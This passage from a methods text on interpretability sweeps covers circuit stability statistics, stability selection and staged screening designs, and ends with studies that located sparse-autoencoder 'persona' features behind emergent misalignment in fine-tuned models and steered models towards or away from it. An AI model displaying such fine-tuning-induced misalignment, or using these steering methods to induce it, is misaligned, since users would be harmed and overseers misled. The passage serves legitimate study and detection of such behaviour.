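To separate the effect of prompt sampling from the effect of the analysis settings, a researcher can split the prompts in half and run each version of the analysis on both halves. Differences between halves under the same settings come from sampling. The network itself has no randomness, so if the results for one half change when the settings change, the settings are the cause.

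### Agreement between two lists

The Jaccard index divides the number of components on both lists by the number on either. For two lists of length $k$ that share $m$ components, it is

$$J = \frac{m}{2k-m}$$

Two top-20 lists that share 15 components have a Jaccard index of 15/25, or 0.6. They would need to share 18 to exceed 0.8. If the lists have different lengths, the index can't exceed the shorter length divided by the longer, so a list of 10 contained in a list of 100 scores only 0.1.

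Two random lists of length $k$ from $N$ components share $k^2/N$ components on average. For two top-20 lists from 10,000 neurons, that is 0.04 neurons, so about 96% of pairs share nothing and the average Jaccard index is 0.001. Two random top-20 lists from GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads share an average of 2.8 heads, for an index of about 0.08. Sharing three components is therefore about what chance would produce in a sweep over these heads, but almost impossible by chance in a sweep over 10,000 neurons.

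Rank correlation uses every component instead of only the top few. If $d_i$ is the difference between component $i$'s ranks in the two analyses, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

The Spearman correlation between two full rankings can be very high even when their top components are completely different. Suppose two analyses rank 144 heads identically, except that the top five in one are sixth to tenth in the other, and vice versa. The correlation is 0.9995, but the top-five lists have no heads in common.

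In the example sweep with 1,600 prompts, the same five neurons take the top five places in practically every repetition, but the rank correlation averages only about 0.002 because the other 9,995 neurons are in random order each time. To check whether the important components are the same, a researcher should compare the tops of the lists, preferably at several lengths, because a few near-ties can change the result at any one length.

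### Resampled prompts and changed settings

Méloux and colleagues measured both sources of variation for EAP-IG, a version of attribution patching that averages the slope over several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. EAP-IG scores edges, the connections between components, and a selection rule then uses the scores to choose which edges form the circuit. The researchers applied it to GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, on tasks that included naming recipients and choosing years.

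The published average Jaccard index is 0.56 when the prompts are bootstrap-resampled (100 times), 0.79 when new datasets are generated, and 0.80 when the prompts are paraphrased. The paraphrasing average leaves out a verb-agreement task, so the table compares the five combinations of model and task that all three averages include. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

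| Change to the prompts | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.43 | 38% |
| New datasets | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.80 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the specific edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. However, new datasets also contain sampling noise, and a bootstrap should vary about as much as fresh datasets of the same size. The large gap between the bootstrap and new-dataset results suggests that something else differed, perhaps dataset size. The error rates also suggest this, since the error for recipients in Llama-3.2-1B was 66% with the bootstrap and 15% with new datasets.

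Changing the settings while keeping the data fixed also greatly changed which edges were selected. On the years data, with the instruction-tuned Llama model, one configuration selected 28 edges and another selected 10. The two circuits shared only three edges but performed about equally well, with error rates of 19% and 20%.

The paper tentatively suggests a minimum average Jaccard index of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples for calling a circuit stable. This threshold is much harder to reach with short lists. The same Llama model's circuits for recipients had between 3 and 12 edges, and two six-edge circuits that differ in a single edge have a Jaccard index of only 0.71.

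### Different circuits for the same task

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task and settings fixed and changed only how common the words in the prompts were. Each prompt contained five words, a sixth word, ten distracting words and the first five again, and the model had to predict the sixth. They used four bands of word frequency and a mixed control, with three separately generated datasets for each, which gave 75 circuits across five Pythia models. They found the circuits with ACDC, which goes through a network's edges and removes each one that changes the output by less than a threshold when removed.

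Circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard index between 0.37 and 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from the same band, found on different datasets, scored only 0.013 to 0.032 higher. Most of the disagreement therefore appears without any change in word frequency, so it is weak evidence that the models handle rare and common words differently.

Makou and colleagues tested whether the remaining differences mattered by starting with the edges selected in all five conditions and adding those selected in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on other bands by 81 to 97% as much as on that condition's own band, which suggests that their effect was mostly not specific to it. In all but the smallest model, the edges selected in at least three conditions recovered 99% or more of the gap between the edges common to all five and the full circuits.

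The circuits were only partly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, but circuits from the common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words contained more edges. On a second task, verb agreement, the difference was usually reversed, so it doesn't seem to be a general effect of rare words.

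A test on small transformers shows that the method can detect different mechanisms. The researchers trained the models to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and to recall it from a memorised table after another. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same cue and 0.21 between circuits for different cues, and edges specific to one cue gave no benefit on the other. This makes the result for word frequency more convincing, although mechanisms in ordinary pretrained models may be harder to separate than two trained in deliberately.

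### Edges, components and neurons

Circuits with different edges can still contain the same components. Many evaluations obscure this difference by keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore appear to reproduce a behaviour because of edges that the search never selected.

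Most sweeps test components instead of edges, and how stable their lists are can depend on the size of the component. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) took the top 10% of units for each of 1,000 prompts per task, in five models. They counted a unit as part of the task's circuit if it made the list on at least half the prompts. With attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units, the circuit covered a median of 89% of each prompt's list. With individual neurons, it covered only 4%. This does not show that a neuron sweep's averages are unreliable, because a neuron that matters on a fifth of all prompts would be left out of the circuit even if its average effect were stable.

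The scoring method affected which components were listed even more than the task did. For the same task, EAP-IG and another method, relevance patching, produced lists of heads and MLP blocks with a Jaccard index of 0.23. Two different tasks scored with EAP-IG had an index of 0.56, largely because the same MLP blocks appeared on both lists. Removing the EAP-IG circuit for one task lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits for other tasks did. A component can therefore appear on every list because it matters for nearly everything the model does.

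### Specification grids

In a specification grid, researchers list the defensible options for each analysis choice, run every combination and report all the results. Psychologists developed the idea because researchers who try several analyses and report only one can make almost any result look significant.

Two ablation values, two output measures, two sets of templates and three thresholds give 24 analyses, each producing a list of neurons. These require only four sweeps, because a researcher can calculate both measures and apply all three thresholds to the same runs. A neuron on all 24 lists is selected whichever of these options are used. One on only the 12 zero-ablation lists depends on the ablation value for its selection, so the results should show which options produced each list.

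Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two analysts with different defensible settings would describe the same model in the same way. The question bears on the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Mahale analysed the recipient task in GPT-2 small with a grid of seven search objectives, seven ablation methods, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four output measures, three thresholds, two prompt variants and five seeds. One objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 analyses, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit.

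A fixed rule described each circuit by its size and by whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. The most common description, a large circuit in early layers, accounted for 41% of the results, and a small circuit in late layers for 28%. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different descriptions 73.2% of the time. The table shows how often the descriptions differed when both analyses made one of the choices the same way.

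| Held fixed | Pairs with different descriptions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Output measure | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

The seed determined which prompts the analysis used, so sampling error contributed almost nothing at this level of detail. Circuit size mattered far more than any single setting. For random circuits of the same sizes, the descriptions differed 42.3% of the time, so the search finds some consistent structure.

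Mahale also reports that the median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04, but differences in circuit size explain much of this too. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. In 47% of the pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so their index couldn't exceed 0.04 even if the larger contained the smaller. The low median is therefore poor evidence that the circuits have little in common.

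A grid of analyses shows how a result depends on the included options, but the share of analyses that agree is not the probability that the result is true. That share also depends on how the grid is built. Five of Mahale's ablation methods ran with each of four kinds of corrupted prompt, so each counts four times as much as either of the two methods that used none. After the analyses without a circuit were excluded, one of the four output measures accounted for 52% of the remaining analyses.

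A grid also does not correct for sampling error. If all 24 analyses in the sweep above used the same 100 prompts, a neuron that scored high on those prompts by chance could appear on every list.

### Whether different lists mean different mechanisms

Makou and colleagues conclude that circuits with different edges can implement the same computation. Mahale disagrees for the circuits in the grid, because they answered different prompts correctly. Cohen's kappa between two circuits' successes averaged 0.015, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance. Méloux and colleagues take a position between the two. They say instability would be expected if several incompatible explanations fit equally well, but noise in the estimates could also cause it.

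The low kappa is weak evidence of different mechanisms. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were right on about 51% of prompts, close to guessing between two names, so they are not alternative explanations of how the model does the task. Larger circuits reached 95% accuracy and still had a kappa below 0.05, but they made so few mistakes that the low kappa only means the mistakes fell on different prompts.

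The same calculation weakens one of Makou and colleagues' arguments for a shared mechanism. In their four larger models, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93% of prompts. But the circuits were right on 88 to 96% of prompts, so they would match on 79 to 92% even if their mistakes were unrelated. The better evidence is that edges found on one band helped on the others.

The two studies also varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed the words and kept the search method fixed, so their results don't show that circuits found with different ablation methods or output measures are equivalent. Different settings can also produce different lists because they measure different effects, as restoring and corrupting components do in AND and OR circuits.

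When two lists perform equally well, the network may use one mechanism that several sets of edges describe, or separate routes that are each sufficient. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit both explanations and that, as with backup heads, only targeted removal of several circuits could distinguish them.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed repeating a selection on random subsets of the data and keeping whatever it selects most often. For a sweep with a stored table of effects, this requires no further runs of the model:

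1. Draw half the prompts at random. If several prompts share a template, keep them together.
2. Apply the whole selection rule to that half, for example by taking the 20 components with the largest absolute effects.
3. Repeat about 100 times.
4. Report the components that the rule selected in at least a fraction $\pi$ of the repetitions, where $\pi$ is above one half.

If each repetition selects $q$ of $N$ components on average, the expected number of false selections $V$ satisfies

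$$E[V] \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi-1)\,N}$$

With 10,000 neurons, top-20 lists and $\pi$ at 0.9, the bound on false selections is 0.05. This is as strict as Bonferroni, but in the example sweep it would find only about 1.2 of the five real neurons, compared with 3.3 for Bonferroni. Lowering $\pi$ to 0.6 would raise the number found to about 3.1 and the bound to 0.2, although the actual number of false selections would be about 0.03. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) points out that the bound can exceed one. With top-200 lists and $\pi$ at 0.6, for example, it would be 20.

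Stability selection has no advantage over ordinary tests here because a neuron appears on most of the lists only if its average over all 100 prompts is large. It is more useful for procedures that don't produce p-values, such as a greedy search for a circuit. In the original paper, the researchers shuffled all but six of 4,088 gene measurements from 115 bacterial samples, so only those six could predict vitamin production. A standard regression method clearly separated three of the six from the shuffled genes. Stability selection separated at least four, and a version that also randomised the regression ranked all six above every shuffled gene.

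The bound assumes that the procedure does no worse than random guessing and that all components without an effect are equally likely to be selected. The second assumption often fails in a sweep, because neurons whose effects vary more between prompts reach the top 20 by chance more often. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by drawing subsets in pairs, with no overlap between the two subsets in a pair. Their guarantee limits how many components with a low probability of selection reach the final list. With 1,000 components, 50 selected per run and a cutoff of 0.6, the final list contains on average at most a quarter as many components with below-average selection probability as a single run selects.

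This guarantee covers components that the procedure rarely selects, which are not necessarily those without an effect. The top "heads" from Huang's faulty ablation code would probably pass too.

Selection counts across different settings have no such guarantee, because the settings are not random draws, but the counts can still be informative. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for the years task in GPT-2 small, the 330 resulting circuits disagreed a lot, but together they used only 464 of the network's 32,491 possible edges (1.4%).

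Some published lists of components are very stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, and found a Jaccard index of 0.8 to 1.0 across three seeds with different prompts. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports 0.80 to 0.92 across three seeds for 12 combinations of model and task. In the same 12 cases, patching recovered at least 91% of the behaviour. But when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, the score ranged from 24% to 100%, so whether a stable list looks complete can depend on the test.

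## A procedure for sweeps in which a few components matter

The methods for testing, estimating and checking effects each address one problem in a sweep. The procedure below combines them into a sequence of steps, but it is not an established protocol.

1. Before the run, fix the component set, the kind of prompt, the output measure, the smallest effect worth reporting and the null hypothesis. Otherwise it is easy to settle on whichever choices favour an interesting component.
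2. Divide the prompts into a discovery set and a held-out set, keeping each template in one set. A variant of a discovery prompt is not a new prompt.
3. Screen every component on the discovery prompts and keep a short list of the largest absolute effects. This step only ranks components, so it needs no significance test.
4. Test the short list on the held-out prompts, correcting for the length of that list. The correction can ignore all the other components because the held-out prompts played no part in the choice.
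5. Estimate the effects from the held-out prompts alone. The discovery estimates suffer from the winner's curse.
6. Compare the confirmed components with random ones from the same layers. An effect can be well above zero and still be ordinary for its layer.
7. Work out how large an effect the screen could have missed, and patch the confirmed components together as well as singly. Single effects don't reveal backups.
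8. Repeat the confirmation with other defensible settings. Some components may matter only under one kind of ablation or one output measure.

### The example sweep from start to finish

As before, suppose the smallest effect worth reporting is 0.2 logits, so the null hypothesis is an average effect of at most 0.2 in either direction.

Screening 10,000 neurons on 100 discovery prompts takes a million patched runs. The 50 neurons with the largest absolute estimates go on the short list, which puts the cutoff at about 0.28 logits. About 45 of the 50 have no real effect. Each of the five neurons with a real effect has a 98.5% chance of making the list, and all five make it 93% of the time.

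Testing the 50 neurons on 2,000 fresh prompts takes another 100,000 runs and gives a standard error of 0.022. After a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests, a neuron passes if its estimate is above 0.27 or below −0.27. A neuron with a true effect of 0.5 almost always passes, and one with no effect almost never does. Simultaneous intervals for all 50 neurons extend 0.07 logits on either side of each estimate, compared with 0.46 for intervals that cover all 10,000 neurons in the screen.

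The controls need no further runs. Huang built 1,000 control sets by resampling effects already measured for every head, and a researcher can do the same with the discovery table. In that table, the average effect of five random neurons varies by about 0.045 logits, mostly because of noise, while the confirmed neurons average 0.5 logits. This noise widens the control distribution, which makes the comparison stricter.

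The screen misses 5% of neurons with a true effect of 0.45, 44% of those with an effect of 0.3, and 80% of those with an effect of 0.2, so it is too small to reliably find the smallest effects the researcher considers worth reporting. Getting 95% of neurons with an effect of 0.2 onto the short list would take about 500 discovery prompts, or five million runs. The researcher can either do those runs or state that the list is probably incomplete for effects below 0.45.

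With only five confirmed neurons, it is practical to patch every combination, as *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) does for sets of five attention heads. Five neurons have 31 non-empty subsets. Five of these are single neurons, which leaves 26 combinations to patch.

| Step | Patched runs |
|---|---|
| Screen 10,000 neurons on 100 prompts | 1,000,000 |
| Confirm 50 neurons on 2,000 prompts | 100,000 |
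| Patch the other 26 combinations of the five confirmed neurons on 2,000 prompts | 52,000 |
| Repeat the confirmation with two other interventions | 200,000 |
| Total | 1,352,000 |

If the researcher saves the logits, they can compute other output measures without more runs. But repeating the confirmation with other interventions only shows whether the listed neurons still matter. Finding neurons that matter only when patching in the opposite direction requires a second screen, which takes another million runs.

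A shorter list allows more prompts per neuron but is more likely to leave out a real one. With the same 100,000 runs, a list of ten neurons could have 10,000 prompts each and a standard error of 0.01, but it would include all five real neurons only 73% of the time. A list of 200 would include all five 98% of the time, with a standard error of 0.045.

### One, two or three stages

The screen and the confirmation together take 1.1 million runs. The researcher could instead use them all in one stage, with 110 prompts per neuron. The three-stage design below drops weak candidates earlier. Every neuron gets 70 prompts, the top 1,000 get 300 more, and the top 50 of those get 2,000 fresh ones. A neuron counts as "found" if its effect differs significantly from zero after correction.

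| Design | Each real neuron found | All five found | A neuron with an effect of 0.3 found | Standard error of reported effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 75% | 24% | 8% | 0.095 |
| Two stages | 98% | 93% | 56% | 0.022 |
| Three stages | 99% | 97% | 80% | 0.022 |

A single stage does even worse at the stated minimum of 0.2, finding each real neuron only 10% of the time. Its estimates for the neurons it finds are also too high on average.

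Going from one stage to two brings most of the benefit. A third stage helps mainly with weaker effects, but it means making the first cut on fewer prompts, which is more likely to drop neurons that act only on rare prompts. If a neuron matters on 2% of prompts, there is a 24% chance that the first 70 include none of them.

A researcher could go further and decide after every run which component to test next. Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AblateCell*, do this for ablations of computer code. Their components are modules in programs that predict how cells respond to genetic changes, and each test requires training a model again. They treat groups of related ablations as the arms of a slot machine and choose the arm $a$ with the largest value of

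$$\mu_a + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(T+1)}{n_a}}$$

where $\mu_a$ is the average reward from that arm so far, $n_a$ is how often the system has tried it, $T$ is the total number of trials and $\beta$ controls how much the system explores. The reward is the absolute change in performance minus a penalty for computing time. The system identified the critical components with 93.3% accuracy, 53.3 percentage points above a simple heuristic.

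This rule makes sense when each test takes a lot of compute and there are few candidates. In a sweep of 10,000 neurons, it would first have to try every neuron once. It would then test the neurons with the largest average effects most often, even after their importance was clear. A researcher who wants an accurate list would do better to use those runs on neurons near the cutoff.

Asiaee also tested adaptive sampling, but used it to choose interventions for testing one claim rather than to choose components. The method samples suspected failures more often and gives them less weight in the average, so the estimate still describes the original mix of interventions. In five matched runs, adaptive sampling needed a median of 118 samples to show that a simplified image classifier had a fidelity below 0.70, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling. To show that a better one had a fidelity above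 0.90, it needed a median of 3,800, compared with 1,217. Ordinary sampling had the lower median on both tasks, so these results give little reason to expect adaptive sampling to need fewer samples, although Asiaee concludes that it is more useful for finding failures than for certifying success.

Testing components in groups also saves runs. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) zeroed random groups of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads and measured accuracy on school maths problems. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which estimates each head's effect while pushing most estimates to zero. The method assumes that few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up.

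| Method | Ablations tested | Accuracy lost by removing the chosen five heads, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 100 | 41 |
| Random groups | 300 | 52 |
| One head at a time | 1,024 | 48 |
| Greedy selection | 5,120 | 55 |

The group method found damaging sets of heads with a small fraction of the compute, but it was much less reliable at identifying individual heads. With 100 ablations, it recovered on average a third of the top five heads from the one-at-a-time ranking, and with 300 it recovered about half. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads cause most of the damage and the rest matter little, so the two methods rank the rest differently. Group ablation could replace the screen in step 3 when a full screen would take too much compute, but the heads it selects still need to be confirmed individually.

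### OpenAI's search for misalignment features

Emergent misalignment is the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code or wrong health advice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for its cause among 2.1 million sparse-autoencoder features of GPT-4o, in stages:

1. They ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased after fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000.
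2. They steered the original model with each of these features, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations. They used the same strength each time, and kept the 40 features that produced the most misaligned answers.
3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40 and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.
4. They kept the ten features that then caused the most misalignment.

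The first stage requires only recording activations. The second and third take 1,600 steering experiments, whereas steering with every feature at a single strength would take 2.1 million.

The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering against the ten features also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This is good evidence that the features affect the behaviour, because Wang and colleagues had selected them for their effect on the original model.

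The search differs from the procedure above mainly because it uses the same 44 prompts to rank the features, select them and measure their effects, so the reported effects of the final ten are probably somewhat too large. Choosing the steering strength by coherence instead of misalignment avoids adding to that bias.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the first ranking on examples from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The four features that steered misalignment most strongly ranked between 45th and 73rd, so they would have made the top 1,000 with either set of text, but two of the other six would not.

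The original ranks of the final ten features give some idea of what the screen missed. Four ranked in the top 100, five between 101 and 500, and one 573rd. Useful features became rarer further down, but nothing suggests that they stopped at 1,000.

The screen's larger weakness was that it measured changes in activation rather than effects on behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that it could miss the features with the most causal influence. They ranked features with a version of attribution patching, using 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts. The top 100 features in this ranking included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by change in activation. They also plotted the typical range of effects from steering with random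 features as a control, which makes the individual results easier to judge.

The original search also covered only one tail, increases in activation, so it could not have found features whose activation fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 features whose activation had fallen most. Restoring the one that had fallen furthest brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when the researchers steered against them.

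In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open-weight models. They took the 200 features with the largest changes in each direction for each kind of training data, read descriptions of what activated them, and chose about 30 candidates per model. Only 20% of the candidates caused misalignment when used for steering. A feature's rank did not predict its steering effect, so the ranking alone would have been a poor way to identify causes.

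For three of the models, they also steered with 50 features chosen at random from the same top 200. The table shows the average misalignment rate at each feature's best strength, counting only strengths with at most 10% incoherent answers.

| Model | Chosen features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

A permutation test gave a p-value below 0.001 for the difference. The comparison slightly favours the chosen features, because the researchers tried extra strengths for promising ones, but that could hardly explain so large a gap, so reading the descriptions evidently helped a lot. Three of the four successful Llama features had also appeared in an earlier study that selected features differently. The individual rates are less certain than they look, because each comes from 240 answers to only eight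 questions.

### Lessons from genetics, drug discovery and brain imaging

Steps 3 and 4 follow the same logic as genome-wide association studies, which test many genetic variants to find the few that are more common in people with a particular trait. The usual significance threshold in these studies, 5 × 10⁻⁸, amounts to a Bonferroni correction for a million independent tests, and geneticists expect a finding to hold up in a second group of people.

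Genome-wide association studies observe variants instead of changing them. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so a hit often identifies a region of the genome and not the variant responsible. Patching avoids this problem by changing one component at a time. Prompts are also much cheaper than volunteers, so a sweep's confirmation stage can be many times larger than its discovery stage.

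CRISPR screens, which disable genes one at a time and measure the effect on the cells, are closer to ablation. Researchers include guide molecules that target nothing, as controls. They usually target each gene with several guides, because any one guide can fail or cut the wrong DNA. Using several kinds of ablation serves a similar purpose in a sweep, although a correctly written ablation always changes exactly the intended component. Repeating a biological experiment also reduces measurement noise, whereas in a sweep only new prompts provide new information.

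It helps to measure the background with robust statistics, as drug screens show. Suppose five extra neurons in the example sweep disrupt the whole model and have effects of 10 logits each. They raise the standard deviation of the 10,000 estimates from 0.10 to 0.24, so a neuron with an effect of 0.5 logits is only about two standard deviations from zero. The median absolute deviation, multiplied by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, stays at about 0.10 because five extreme values barely change the median.

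Drug researchers typically test a large library at one dose, retest the hits at several doses, and check that a compound isn't merely interfering with the measurement. OpenAI similarly tested 1,000 features at one steering strength, tested the best 40 at 15 strengths, and set a limit on incoherence. A drug company can tolerate missing some good leads because it needs only a few, but a researcher who wants to explain a behaviour needs to know what the screen missed.

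The maximum statistic became a standard tool in brain imaging for testing thousands of locations at once. Researchers in the field also learned not to choose a brain region for its strong response and then measure that response on the same data. Both practices apply directly to sweeps. Methods that look for clusters of neighbouring active locations do not apply, because neurons within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so neuron 501 is no more related to neuron 502 than to any other neuron in the layer.

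### What to report

In a checklist for this kind of experiment, Asiaee asks researchers to state which prompts and interventions a result describes. Those who scan many components should either correct their intervals or say that the intervals are optimistic. The table extends these recommendations to a whole sweep.

| Report | In the example sweep |
|---|---|
| Every component tried, including those left out of the results | 10,000 neurons |
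| Prompts and templates in each set | 100 discovery and 2,000 held-out prompts, independent of each other |
| Intervention and direction | Clean activation into the corrupted run |
| Output measure and average gap | Logit difference, with a gap of 6 logits |
| Null hypothesis | An average effect of at most 0.2 logits in either direction |
| Rule for the short list, and any early dropping | The 50 largest absolute estimates, no early dropping |
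| Correction and resulting threshold | Bonferroni for 50 tests, 0.27 logits |
| Effects with intervals | Held-out estimates, plus or minus 0.07 |
| Controls | Random sets of five from the same layers, with the number of sets and their range |
| Effects the screen could miss | 5% of neurons at 0.45 logits, 44% at 0.3, 80% at 0.2 |
| Joint effects | All 31 combinations of the five confirmed neurons |
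| Other settings tried | Which neurons passed under each |

Publishing the full table of effects as well allows other researchers to apply a different threshold or null hypothesis without repeating the runs.

### Two objections

The screen is exploratory and needs no tests. Researchers can rank components however they like, look at examples, follow hunches and abandon the ranking. They need a test when they claim that a particular component matters. Vetter and colleagues chose their candidates carefully, and four in five still failed when they tried steering with them. Researchers can still run a valid test after exploring, as long as they set some prompts aside first.

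A stronger objection is that researchers already catch false positives by verifying their top components directly, but whether they do depends on how they verify. Exactly patching a component that attribution patching has flagged removes the approximation error. If the prompts are the same, it doesn't remove any chance effects from the choice of prompts.

Earlier research can also help verify the components a sweep selects. Research on arithmetic had already identified the two heads that accounted for most of the effect in Bair and colleagues' maths results, and found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Five heads drawn at random from 1,024 would include both about once in 50,000 draws. This overlap is stronger evidence for those two heads than a small p-value from the same sweep would be, but it isn't evidence for the other three.

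Using fresh prompts removes the need to correct for all 10,000 neurons. Correcting for the 50 neurons on the short list still matters if the null hypothesis is an effect of exactly zero. Without this correction, about two of the 45 neurons with no effect would pass at the 5% level. The correction raises the threshold from 0.04 to 0.07 logits, which causes almost no additional misses when the real effects are 0.5. With a minimum effect of 0.2, the threshold is 0.24 without the correction and 0.27 with it, and both select the same neurons in almost every repetition of the example sweep.
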